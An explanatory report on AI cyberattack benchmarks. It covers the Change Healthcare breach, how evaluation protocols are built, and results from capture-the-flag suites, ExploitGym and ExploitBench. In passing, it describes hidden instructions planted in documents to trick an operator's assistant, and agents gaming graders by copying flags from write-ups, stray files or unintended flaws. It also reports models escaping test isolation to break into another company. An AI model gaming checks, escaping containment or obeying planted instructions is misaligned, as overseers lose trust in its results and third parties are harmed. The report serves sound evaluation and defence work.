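# AI benchmarks for testing how vulnerable critical systems are: what structured evaluations can and cannot show

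## What is being tested: the AI, the system or its operator?

AI benchmarks for cybersecurity test how well AI systems find and exploit weaknesses in software and computer networks. Each benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can compare AI systems. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups all run such tests. Hospitals, banks, power grids and water utilities rely on software too, but whether a benchmark score is evidence of how vulnerable they are depends on what the test measured.

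In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American health care company UnitedHealth Group. Change Healthcare is a clearing house that carries insurance checks, prescriptions, claims and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. It handles 15 billion transactions a year, touching one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Witty (2024), told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* that on 12 February the criminals used stolen login details to enter a portal for reaching office desktops remotely. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, on top of the password. Once inside, they moved through the network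 and copied data. Nine days after getting in, they ran ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key, and Witty decided to pay.

UnitedHealth cut off Change Healthcare's data centres and rebuilt its systems from scratch. Some services stayed down for more than two months, according to a letter from Ron Wyden, then chairman of the Senate Finance Committee (2024). In an AHA survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals in March 2024, 74% reported direct effects on patient care and 94% reported financial effects; a third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. UnitedHealth told Becker's Hospital Review that its final count of people affected was about 192.7 million (*Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*). The company first expected the attack to cost it $1.6 billion, Healthcare Dive reported. It cost $3.09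 billion in 2024, which Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack* breaks down into $2.2 billion of direct response costs and $867 million of business disruption.

The portal required only a password, and someone who had one got in. Which kind of test would have found that weakness?

### The basic vocabulary

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, configuration or design that an attacker could use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen official definitions of the term in its glossary. Most cover security procedures and internal controls as well as code, but a few cover only software errors. The definition has to be wide to clearly include the missing second factor at Change Healthcare, which is hard to count as a software error because the portal's software may have worked exactly as its makers intended. A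 test built only from catalogued software bugs would have left out this vulnerability.

An *exploit* is a working method that uses a vulnerability to gain an effect the owner did not allow, such as reading private records or taking over a machine. According to IEEE, the engineers' professional body, a vulnerability causes harm only if an attacker is able to exploit it and has a path to reach it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. Nothing in Witty's account suggests that the criminals needed a zero-day to get through the portal.

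An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools such as a command line to work through many steps, choosing each one based on the result of the last. To test whether an agent can carry out a long attack, testers usually give it a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network where it can't harm anyone.

*Critical infrastructure* means the services that a society cannot do without for long, such as energy, water, transport and health care, and the systems that run them. Much of it relies on *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers. NIST's examples of operational technology also include building management and fire control systems, so hospitals have some too. Other critical systems only move data, as Change Healthcare's did. When they stopped, patients reportedly could not collect their prescriptions.

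### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

AI plays no part in Witty's account of the attack. But AI changes how quickly and cheaply someone can find another portal like that one.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, took this view in its annual review of November 2026. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports that none of the AI use the centre saw in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. Familiar weaknesses still account for most successful attacks. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began by one of four routes, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. One of these is the misuse of valid accounts, which is how the criminals entered Change Healthcare. But weaknesses that organisations had put up with for years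 can now be found and exploited "at a scale and pace that was once unimaginable", according to the centre's head, Richard Horne, quoted in Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026).

A US National Academies expert consultation reached a similar view in June, summarised in Galvin's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). The experts expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because it cuts the time, expertise and effort an attack takes, though defenders may gain the advantage later if they invest. They also warn that AI's cyber abilities are changing faster than anyone can measure them, which is a large part of why the tests have become a policy matter. RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026), for instance, opens with the Change Healthcare attack and goes on to propose AI benchmarks as a way to make software safer.

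### Model, system and operator

A single benchmark score can mix together what an AI model can exploit, how well a particular system resists attack, and how ready the system's operator is.

A benchmark can test the AI model itself, for example by measuring whether it can produce a working exploit when given a program with a known flaw and a fixed computing budget. The UK AI Security Institute compares models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network stays the same while the models change, so if other conditions also stay the same, the institute can learn something about the models from differences in their scores. Such a test could not have caught the weakness at Change Healthcare, however well designed it was, because it did not include the company's portal.

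To learn how well a particular system resists attack, a tester has to attack that system or a faithful copy of it. The test might check whether someone with a stolen password can get through a portal, or count the usable flaws in a body of code. The NCSC's Project DROMOS is a test of the second kind. It uses advanced AI models to look for vulnerabilities in government code, and its pilot uncovered hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. DROMOS tests the code rather than the AI, although a test of the model could look much the same, since in both an AI searches code for flaws.

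If a model reports hundreds of potential issues, the code could be weak, the model could be very good at finding flaws, or the testers could have been generous about what counts as a potential issue. A reader can't tell how much each of these contributed from one model's count on one body of code. Running the same model on other code would help, and so would having people confirm which issues an attacker could use.

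A test of the system would have caught the weakness at Change Healthcare without any AI, provided it included the server that hosted the portal. A tester with one valid password would have discovered at the first login that the portal required nothing else. In UnitedHealth Group's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*, the company told senators that inside and outside assessors had regularly reviewed both UnitedHealth and Change Healthcare, and that certain Change Healthcare systems held certificates under HITRUST, a common security framework. It did not answer the senators' question about whether those audits had detected the missing authentication. In October, Wyden (2024) followed up by asking whether auditors had reviewed the security of that particular server before the attack. A certificate for certain systems may be sound without giving a hospital any information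 about the system attackers use to get in.

*Readiness* is an operator's ability to find and fix weaknesses, detect an attack, contain it and recover. It includes, for example, how quickly the operator notices an intruder who has logged in with a valid password, and how quickly it gets the service running again. One test of readiness is a threat-led penetration test, an authorised attack on a live organisation modelled on the methods of its likely attackers. The NCSC is preparing a scheme to vouch for firms that carry out simulated attacks of this general kind.

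Readiness doesn't reduce well to one number, and Change Healthcare shows why. Its record was very uneven:

- **Fixing.** UnitedHealth says that its policies required multi-factor authentication on external-facing applications, and that the portal ran on an old server it had acquired with Change Healthcare in late 2022 and was still bringing up to standard. The chairman of the Senate Finance Committee disputes this. He cites Witty's own testimony that older technology could in some situations have other controls instead. On either account the rule did nothing for the server that mattered, more than a year after the purchase.
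- **Detecting.** The criminals copied health data between 17 and 20 February. UnitedHealth's account of its response starts on the 21st, with the ransomware.
- **Containing.** Inside Change Healthcare the attackers got as far as the server that manages accounts across the whole company. Outside it, Witty said, there was no evidence of any spread at all.
- **Recovering.** Systems that ran in the cloud came back within days. Those on the company's own machines took far longer.

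Wyden argues in his letter that access to one remote server should never lead to a ransomware infection so bad that a company has to rebuild everything. That seems right, and it means that a test that caught the missing second factor would have found only the first of several failures. An attacker with another stolen password could still have exploited the others.

The operator, UnitedHealth, looked strong on paper. It told the senators that it had more than 1,300 people working on information security, spent about $300 million a year on it, and thwarted more than 450,000 attempted intrusions annually. The last figure counts only the attempts that failed, so it can't serve as a test score, even though it looks a bit like a high one.

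Many operators have far fewer resources. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which rely heavily on old software, staff their security roles poorly and struggle to keep up with best practice. The paper objects that people debating whether AI will favour attackers or defenders tend to picture a well-equipped company, when most companies are nothing like this. If so, the same model and the same flaw can lead to very different outcomes, and no test of the model will measure that difference. A large bank might fix the flaw within a day of hearing about it, while a small water utility leaves it in place for months because the only person who could fix it has other work.

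### The operator's own AI tools

People also use "AI security testing" to mean testing the AI tools that an operator itself uses. Suppose a hospital gives its staff an AI assistant that can open patient records and send messages. An outsider could try to trick the assistant into sending records out, for example by hiding instructions in a document that it will read. A tester could plant such a document in a copy of the hospital's system and see what the assistant does. This test treats the AI as the target and doesn't measure its hacking ability. A model that scores poorly on every hacking benchmark might still be very easy to fool.

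*On AI Security* (2026), a post on Schneier on Security, the blog of the security specialist Bruce Schneier, recommends a report which argues that nobody can make an AI secure by maximising its score on a security benchmark. The report gives two reasons: benchmarks do not work for measuring AI capabilities in general, and security is an emergent property of a whole system. The first reason looks too strong, because completing an attack on a simulated network does show that a model can carry out that attack. The second is much harder to dispute. Whether the hospital's assistant leaks records depends on which records it can open and on whether anything checks its outgoing messages, and the hospital decides both. The report draws on the history of ordinary software, where over some thirty years security engineers went from attacking finished programs from the outside to analysing code and designs,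 and eventually to standards for how firms build software.

An operator also cannot test tools it does not know about. The NCSC's review warns of "shadow AI", where staff move sensitive data onto personal devices to use AI tools their employer has not approved.

### Validity

In testing, *validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. It is a property of the conclusion, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and useless for another.

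Suppose a model takes over a simulated hospital network in nine attempts out of ten. This is good evidence that the model can carry out that attack on that network, given the tools and access it had. It is hardly evidence that nine in ten real hospitals would fall to the same model, because all ten attempts targeted the same simulated hospital. The score also does not show how soon a real hospital's staff would have noticed the intruder, unless the testers had somebody watching the network and trying to stop the attack.

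## How is a test of AI hacking ability built?

Testers choose which tools the model gets, where it starts, and what counts as taking over a system. These choices are part of the *evaluation protocol*, the full set of rules for a test. A model that takes over a simulated hospital in nine attempts out of ten under one protocol might succeed every time or never under another.

Official guidance on protocols is recent and unfinished. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models, published a draft for comment under the number NIST AI 800-2. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft applies to agents as well as language models and runs from choosing a benchmark to reporting the result. In July a network of nine countries and the European Union published its own advice, International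 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It formally leaves out tests of agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. (By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. Most of its work on testing appeared under the old name.)

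Suppose testers want to know whether an AI agent could steal a patient's record from a small hospital. The hospital has a booking website open to the internet, a server for staff files and a database of patient records. The hospital and all its numbers are invented for this example.

### The threat

The International Network advises testers to first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. For a hacking test, that means describing an attacker.

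Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, describe a criminal who has the best AI agents but little skilled labour, and who wants to make as much money as possible from many victims. This attacker doesn't need to be reliable, because if an attempt costs almost nothing, one success in fifty may pay for the other forty-nine. They conclude that failures hardly hold the attacker back. That goes a little far, since failed attempts can alert defenders, who can warn others. Still, a score of 2% could be alarming. The same agent is close to useless to a spy who needs one particular hospital's records and expects the hospital to lock them out after the first noisy mistake.

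The invented test assumes the attacker is a criminal with little skill, no inside knowledge and a list of several hundred small hospitals. The agent will therefore start with only the hospital's web address. The testers will treat even a low success rate as a finding, because it could still mean several break-ins across the whole list.

### The tasks

A tester can collect hacking puzzles from old competitions or start from the whole attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) gave the fullest early account of the second approach. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, objected that earlier tests didn't show defenders what to do. If a model does well on a puzzle about taking programs apart, a company can't tell from the score whether to protect its programs better, change how it responds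 to intrusions, or do nothing.

Their framework borrows a seven-phase model of an attack from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares an exploit or malicious software (weaponisation), gets it to the target (delivery) and triggers it (exploitation). The attacker then sets up lasting access (installation), controls the compromised machines remotely (command and control), and finally steals, encrypts or destroys something (actions on objectives).

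The DeepMind team put together a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians choose a basket of goods to measure inflation. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued. They favoured attacks that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. This gave them seven patterns, including phishing, denial of service and zero-day attacks.

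Next they looked for bottlenecks, the phases that cost attackers most, because AI help matters most there. To check their first list, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of 13 major attacks, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. For each phase, an expert estimated how many days a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The team converted the days to dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

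Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven attacks and accounted for 19%. Installation was a bottleneck in only two and accounted for 3%, which is somewhat at odds with the paper's conclusion that testers have neglected AI's potential to help attackers keep a foothold. The numbers are also fragile, because only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack and a single case could greatly change an average. The last phase cost $525,000 on average with the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 in the sample, and $16,500 without it.

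For the invented hospital, suppose experts estimate ten days of work:

| Phase of the attack | Days | Share | Bottleneck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the hospital's systems | 2 | 20% | Yes |
| Building a working exploit for the website | 4 | 40% | Yes |
| Using it to get in | 0.5 | 5% | No |
| Moving from the website to the records database | 3 | 30% | Yes |
| Copying the record | 0.5 | 5% | No |

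An agent could get a perfect score on a test of copying alone, but even if it did the copying instantly, it would save the attacker only half a day out of ten. The testers therefore build one long task that includes all three bottlenecks. But if the agent fails, they can't tell from the overall score whether it could have done the later steps, so they also record how far it gets.

DeepMind's benchmark had 50 challenges, which outside organisations helped write from scratch so that no model could have seen them in training. Some covered a single flaw on a single machine or service, some required the agent to avoid detection, and others involved a simulated network. The designers kept the target narrow in the single-flaw challenges, partly to stop the agent from getting in with stolen credentials. That makes sense for measuring skill with exploits, but it means these challenges don't test whether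 an agent could break in with stolen credentials, as the criminals did at Change Healthcare.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. It solved 12 of 50 challenges according to the paper's first version, and 11 according to a later one. In the first version's count, it solved both trivial challenges, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that the model could not carry out a complete attack. That conclusion was reasonable in early 2025, but it doesn't show what models from late 2026 can do.

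### Environment and starting access

The testers now need a mock hospital network to attack. They could set up three bare machines in an afternoon. A more realistic copy would also have ordinary staff traffic, irrelevant files, faulty machines, and defenders watching for intruders. Each addition makes the result more informative about real hospitals and usually makes the agent's job harder. The invented test includes traffic and clutter but no active defenders.

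The test environment also has to contain the agent. In July 2026, models OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into another company's systems. In October, three US agencies, including NIST, published voluntary practices for AI training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists several of them, such as giving agents the least access they need, using infrastructure only once, and sending all traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved addresses.

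Isolation changes what the test measures, however, because an agent in a sealed network can't look up software manuals or download tools as real attackers can. But with full internet access, it may find the answer to the task. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* settles on a compromise for hacking tests, letting agents install software packages and visit a short list of approved sites. The invented test allows the same access.

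The agent's starting access can matter as much as the model. In the hospital test, the agent begins outside, with no password. If the testers gave it a staff member's login, it could skip the website entirely. That would remove the two hardest days of study and four days of exploit-building from the task, and the score would probably rise. The test would then measure how much damage an attacker could do with one stolen password, which may be more useful to a hospital worried about an attack like the one on Change Healthcare.

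Hints work similarly. An agent that is told which flaw to use only has to exploit it. Without that hint, it has to find the flaw first. Zhuo and colleagues point out that this is much harder in a large project, because the agent must work out how data moves through the whole program before it can write an input that triggers the flaw. The hospital's website runs old software with a publicly known flaw, but the testers don't tell the agent this.

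Rules about what an agent may look up can also change its score. CAISI used to forbid agents to look up any extra details about a known flaw. It then decided this was too strict, because human researchers would often download the program's source code and study it. Its new rule allows the source code but forbids detailed analyses of the flaw and ready-made exploits. Success under this rule shows that an agent can work out an attack from the code, whereas an agent with no restrictions might only have found an existing attack online.

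### Tools, scaffold and safeguards

A language model on its own only produces text. A *scaffold*, the software around the model, turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. DeepMind's scaffold let Gemini run commands on a computer and helped it recover from errors, but allowed only 30 commands per attempt. A model that ran out of commands halfway through an attack would be counted as failing, even if it could have succeeded with more. Such limits can change scores a great deal.

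So the score measures the model and scaffold together. To compare two models, testers can give both the same scaffold and prompt, but a prompt that suits one may work poorly for the other. To find the most each model can do, they should adapt the set-up to each, but then the scores partly reflect the testers' effort. The International Network accepts either approach, depending on the purpose, but wants the grading to stay the same in both.

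If testers adapt the set-up by adjusting a prompt until the agent breaks into the hospital, they fit the prompt to that hospital. The network calls tuning and reporting on the same tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests trying ideas on two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the set, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run. The invented test has only one task, so its testers tune their scaffold on a simulated library and a simulated clinic instead of the hospital.

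The test's builders must then decide whether to leave on the model's *safeguards*, the measures that make it refuse harmful requests or that block its answers. With safeguards on, the test measures what an ordinary customer could get from the model, provided the customer doesn't find a way around them. Turning them off comes closer to measuring everything the model can do. It also matches the situation of an attacker running an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, because that attacker can remove the safeguards.

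Testers worried about national security usually want the second measure. Developers often provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, and OpenAI disabled certain safeguards in its own hacking tests for the same reason. There is no single correct setting, but a score is very hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

The hospital's testers run the test with safeguards off and then on. With them off, the agent gets the record in six attempts out of ten. With them on, it succeeds once, refuses eight times and fails once. Someone who saw only "one in ten" might conclude that the model is bad at hacking, when it mostly declined to try. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 records of real test runs and found both refusals and faults in how agents used their tools.

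### The success check

Testers can use several kinds of *success check* to determine whether the agent got the record, and each can go wrong in a different way.

The simplest way to check whether an attack succeeded is to use a hidden string. The testers put a long random code somewhere that the agent should reach only by completing the attack, and a program looks for that code in what the agent produces. This check is quick and inexpensive, and it shows clearly whether the code appeared, but not how the agent got it. CAISI found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had solved old competition puzzles by downloading other people's write-ups and copying the codes from them. In another case, the testers had accidentally left a code in a settings file. DeepMind counted a success if the code appeared anywhere in a command, its output or the model's text, so an agent could in principle have passed by printing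 a file without noticing the code in it.

For flaws that make a program crash, testers can run the agent's input on two copies of the program, one from before the flaw was repaired and one from after. If only the unrepaired copy crashes, the input very probably triggered the flaw. A person doesn't have to judge the result, and the agent can't pass by crashing both copies for an unrelated reason. But a repair sometimes fixes several faults at once, so the agent may have triggered the wrong one. If the repair was incomplete, a correct input may crash both copies and get no credit. More importantly, an attacker who can crash a program often needs to do much more to control it, and many serious weaknesses, such as Change Healthcare's, never cause a crash.

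A stricter check requires the agent to prove a defined level of control, such as by reading a protected file, creating a new one, or running commands as the machine's administrator. An agent that can read one file might therefore get full marks on one test and none on another that demands administrator rights. The check can also pass an agent that produces the right effect by the wrong method. In one task that CAISI describes, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. It flooded the server with random data instead, the server stopped responding, and the grading program recorded a success.

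Network logs and transcripts can fill this gap. A network log records which machines exchanged data and when, and a transcript records the agent's commands and what came back. Together they can show whether the agent went through the website to reach the database. But encryption hides the contents of network traffic, and an attacker with enough control of a machine can alter the logs kept on it. Logs and transcripts also take a long time to read, so CAISI has several AI models read the transcripts and flag suspicious runs for people to check. The AI reviewers did noticeably better once CAISI gave them the intended solution, but they can still miss things or raise false alarms.

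The Berkeley researchers behind ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, assumed from the start that models would look for shortcuts and included a way to detect them, Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*.

In the hospital test, the testers put a fresh random code in a fictional patient's record before every attempt, so that no earlier answer can help. Then they read the logs of every apparent success. Suppose the agent seems to have succeeded seven times, but in one run it found the code in a backup file that the testers had forgotten to delete. Whether this counts as cheating is debatable, because a real hospital might leave backups exposed too. The testers set out to measure the route through the website, so they reject that run, which leaves the six successes out of ten, and describe it in their report.

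### The human baseline

Whether six out of ten is impressive depends on how hard the task is for people. The International Network therefore recommends comparing AI results with human performance, using statistically robust human figures.

DeepMind's human figures were experts' estimates of how long the work would take, not measured times. Estimates cost far less than timing real people, and for something like the attack on Ukraine's grid there may be no safe way to time anybody. But experts can misjudge a task badly. Timing people also raises problems, such as how to count those who give up. If the testers leave them out, the average time covers only the people who found the task manageable.

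The choice of people to compare the AI with also matters. Professional attackers set a higher bar than the hospital's own computer staff would. If the worry is that AI will help unskilled criminals, it may be right to compare beginners who have the AI with beginners who don't. This measures *uplift*, the improvement that the AI's help brings.

In the hospital test, four professional testers attempt the same task with the same starting access, tools and rules. All four succeed, in a median time of three days. The experts had estimated nine days for the three bottlenecks, so a comparison with that estimate would have made the agent look three times as useful as it was.

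Once testers know how long a task takes a human, they can estimate how much the AI saves an attacker, which was the purpose of the DeepMind framework. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed measuring how much faster an attack phase becomes with AI, how often it succeeds, how much less skill it needs and how easily an attacker could repeat it against other targets. They would then combine the results into one "cost differential score", perhaps giving more weight to common or critical attacks. Their Gemini scores are success rates, which can't be converted into savings without a human baseline.

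For the hospital the sum is simple. At DeepMind's salary of $500,000 and 250 working days a year, a specialist costs $2,000 a day, so three days cost $6,000. Suppose each AI attempt costs $60. If attempts are independent and failures do no other harm, the expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate:

$60 ÷ 0.6 = $100

If the agent succeeded only once in twenty attempts, a success would cost $1,200, still an 80% saving. This calculation underlies the worry about cheap, unreliable attackers. It depends heavily on the assumption that failed attempts have no other consequences, and would no longer hold if the hospital blocked the attacker after the second attempt.

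### What is reported

A percentage score alone omits most of what a reader needs. The International Network wants testers to keep complete logs and to record the model version, the company serving it, the settings and the exact version of the test's code. They should also state how uncertain the result is. CAISI's draft likewise calls for confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026).

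For six successes in ten attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 31% to 83%. More attempts would narrow the interval, but it would still describe only this simulated hospital. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on a fixed set of tasks from accuracy on the wider class of tasks that the set represents. To estimate accuracy on the wider class, the testers would need other simulated hospitals, with other software and other mistakes.

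Averages can also hide where an agent fails. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that testers should run every task several times and publish how much the outcomes vary. One agent may always fail on the same tasks, while another with the same average fails unpredictably. The same distinction is useful within a single attack. The hospital's defenders learn much more if all four failed attempts stopped between the website and the database than if each stopped somewhere different, because they can see which barrier held.

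The hospital's testers can now report that the agent reached a patient record on one simulated network in six of ten attempts, at $60 an attempt. The agent started from the internet with no password or hints and could use only approved websites. Its safeguards were off, and the network had no defenders. Professionals needed a median of three days. With safeguards on, the agent succeeded once and refused eight times. Using this report and the published settings, another team could repeat the test, and a hospital could see how its own network differs from the simulated one.

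## What do tests on single software flaws show?

The invented hospital test put a whole attack into one task. Most public benchmarks of AI hacking use much narrower tasks, in which an agent tries to break one program or solve one puzzle. Testers can run hundreds of these tasks and score them mostly by machine. AI companies often publish the results when they release a model.

The tests differ most in how much the agent knows at the start. They range from giving it a known flaw and an input that triggers it to giving it the latest version of a widely used program with no known usable flaw. A model that does well when given a flaw can fail completely when it has to find one.

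### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Early benchmarks used capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained security puzzles that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden string. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 95 such tasks at four difficulty levels. It built the advanced ones with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. These tasks include taking programs apart to see how they work, exploiting memory errors, attacking cryptography and unpacking disguised malicious software.

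OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic had released only to a small group, solved 68.6%. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6%.

The gap between the top two models is within the margin of error, so the scores don't show which is better. If the expert level contains about a quarter of the 95 tasks, a single task accounts for about four points, which is more than the gap of less than three points between the two models. In April, The Decoder reported AISI's expert-level figure for Mythos Preview as 73%, which would have put it first. The lead of 16 points or more over the two weaker models is harder to attribute to chance.

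The lower levels no longer distinguish between the leading models. All of them have solved every basic task since at least February 2026, and GPT-5.5 solved 99% of practitioner-level tasks.

AISI also uses self-contained tasks to estimate the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length models could handle had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. By May it was running out of tasks that were long enough. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, although AISI had deliberately kept the token budget low. There are also few human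 timings for those six, so their length is uncertain. AISI could establish that the models can complete tasks this long, but not the length at which they start to fail.

A more basic limitation of puzzles is that somebody wrote them to be solved. The agent knows there is a weakness, and the program around it is usually small. Real programs can have hundreds of thousands of lines, and many of their flaws may be useless to an attacker.

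### A known flaw and an input that triggers it

CVE-Bench and BountyBench were early attempts to use real flaws. CVE-Bench takes them from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and BountyBench from bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people for reporting flaws. Both are small, and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) counts 40 tasks in each. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes both as tests on web applications and notes that the best agents could exploit up to 13% of the tasks in CVE-Bench. BountyBench splits the work into detecting, exploiting and repairing a flaw, and marks each as a pass or a fail.

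ExploitGym is more than twenty times larger, with 898 tasks. Of these, 520 involve flaws in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 involve flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 involve flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Researchers from several universities and a Max Planck Institute designed the benchmark. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are co-authors, and their companies helped with model access and some of the runs.

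The agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to turn these into an exploit that runs code with unauthorized privileges. A fresh hidden string sits where only code with those privileges can read it. If the agent succeeds, another AI agent reads the record of the run to check that the first one used the assigned flaw.

Turning an input that triggers a flaw into an exploit can take many steps. In one task, GPT-5.4 started with five lines of code that crashed a developers' version of the V8 JavaScript engine but produced only a harmless error in the ordinary version. The model worked out what caused the crash, found a way to make the ordinary version read memory that it shouldn't, and built on this until it could run a command of its own. It could no longer do this when Wang and colleagues switched the browser's usual defences back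 on.

The main results also come from runs with such defences off. With two hours and one attempt per task, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, or about 17% and 13% of the total. GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and no other model exploited more than 15. The models differed most on the kernel tasks, where GPT-5.5 solved 22, Mythos Preview solved 12, and no other model solved more than one. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, so its results aren't fully comparable with GPT-5.5's.

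Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with standard defences on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The lower numbers are a better guide to an attack on well-maintained modern software, though the higher ones could be closer for an operator running very old programs, which may lack some of these defences.

In other ways the benchmark understates what the models can do. It doesn't have a worked solution for every task, so nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable, and a perfect score may be impossible. All the models' runs together, including some longer ones, solved 239 tasks.

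Agents also often got in through a flaw other than the assigned one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 retrieved the hidden string in 226 and 210 tasks, respectively, but only the 157 and 120 in which they used the assigned flaw count as successes. Sometimes an agent found a more useful flaw nearby while examining the assigned one. More rarely, it abandoned the assigned flaw as unworkable and searched for another. The strict count suits comparing models on the same job or judging how serious one flaw is, but a criminal could use either route.

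A model can also score low because it stops early. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited seven flaws, while the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The records show that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable. All these runs had the companies' safety filters switched off. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any task, and in 88% of tasks the filters stopped it before it used any tools.

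### Sixteen stages of progress

In ExploitBench the agent gets a description of the flaw and the text of the official repair, but no input that triggers the flaw. This matches a common danger for operators, because once a software maker publishes a repair, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong, and anyone who hasn't installed the repair is exposed.

The benchmark covers 41 flaws in the browser engine V8, all reported in 2024 or later, and leaves V8's normal defences on. Each model gets three attempts of 300 turns, and its best result at each stage counts. A turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley are at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works for the security company Bugcrowd.

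They divide an exploit into 16 stages in five groups:

- **Reaching the flaw (two stages).** The agent's input makes the engine run the faulty code.
- **Triggering it (three stages).** The unrepaired engine crashes or misbehaves and the repaired one doesn't.
- **Gaining control inside the sandbox (four stages).** The agent can read or change memory within a walled-off area that limits the damage a flaw can do.
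- **Getting outside the sandbox (five stages).** The agent can locate, read or change memory elsewhere in the program.
- **Taking over (two stages).** The agent redirects the program, and finally runs code of its own.

Programs check every stage. To test whether an agent can read memory, for instance, the grader hides a random number there and requires the exploit to return it. The grader repeats the check with new numbers, so a lucky guess or a false claim gets no credit.

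For each group of stages, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model passed at least one stage. For the last group, it counts only flaws on which the model ran its own code.

| Model | Reached the flaw | Triggered it | Control inside sandbox | Outside sandbox | Ran own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
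| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail test that required the agent to run its own code would give five of these six models the same score of zero. It would not show that Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside the sandbox on 16 flaws while Haiku 4.5 rarely triggered one. That difference matters for judging how soon a line of models will become dangerous. A test that counted crashes would understate Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5. It would put Mythos Preview ahead by only 37 to 27, even though only Mythos Preview could regularly run its own code.

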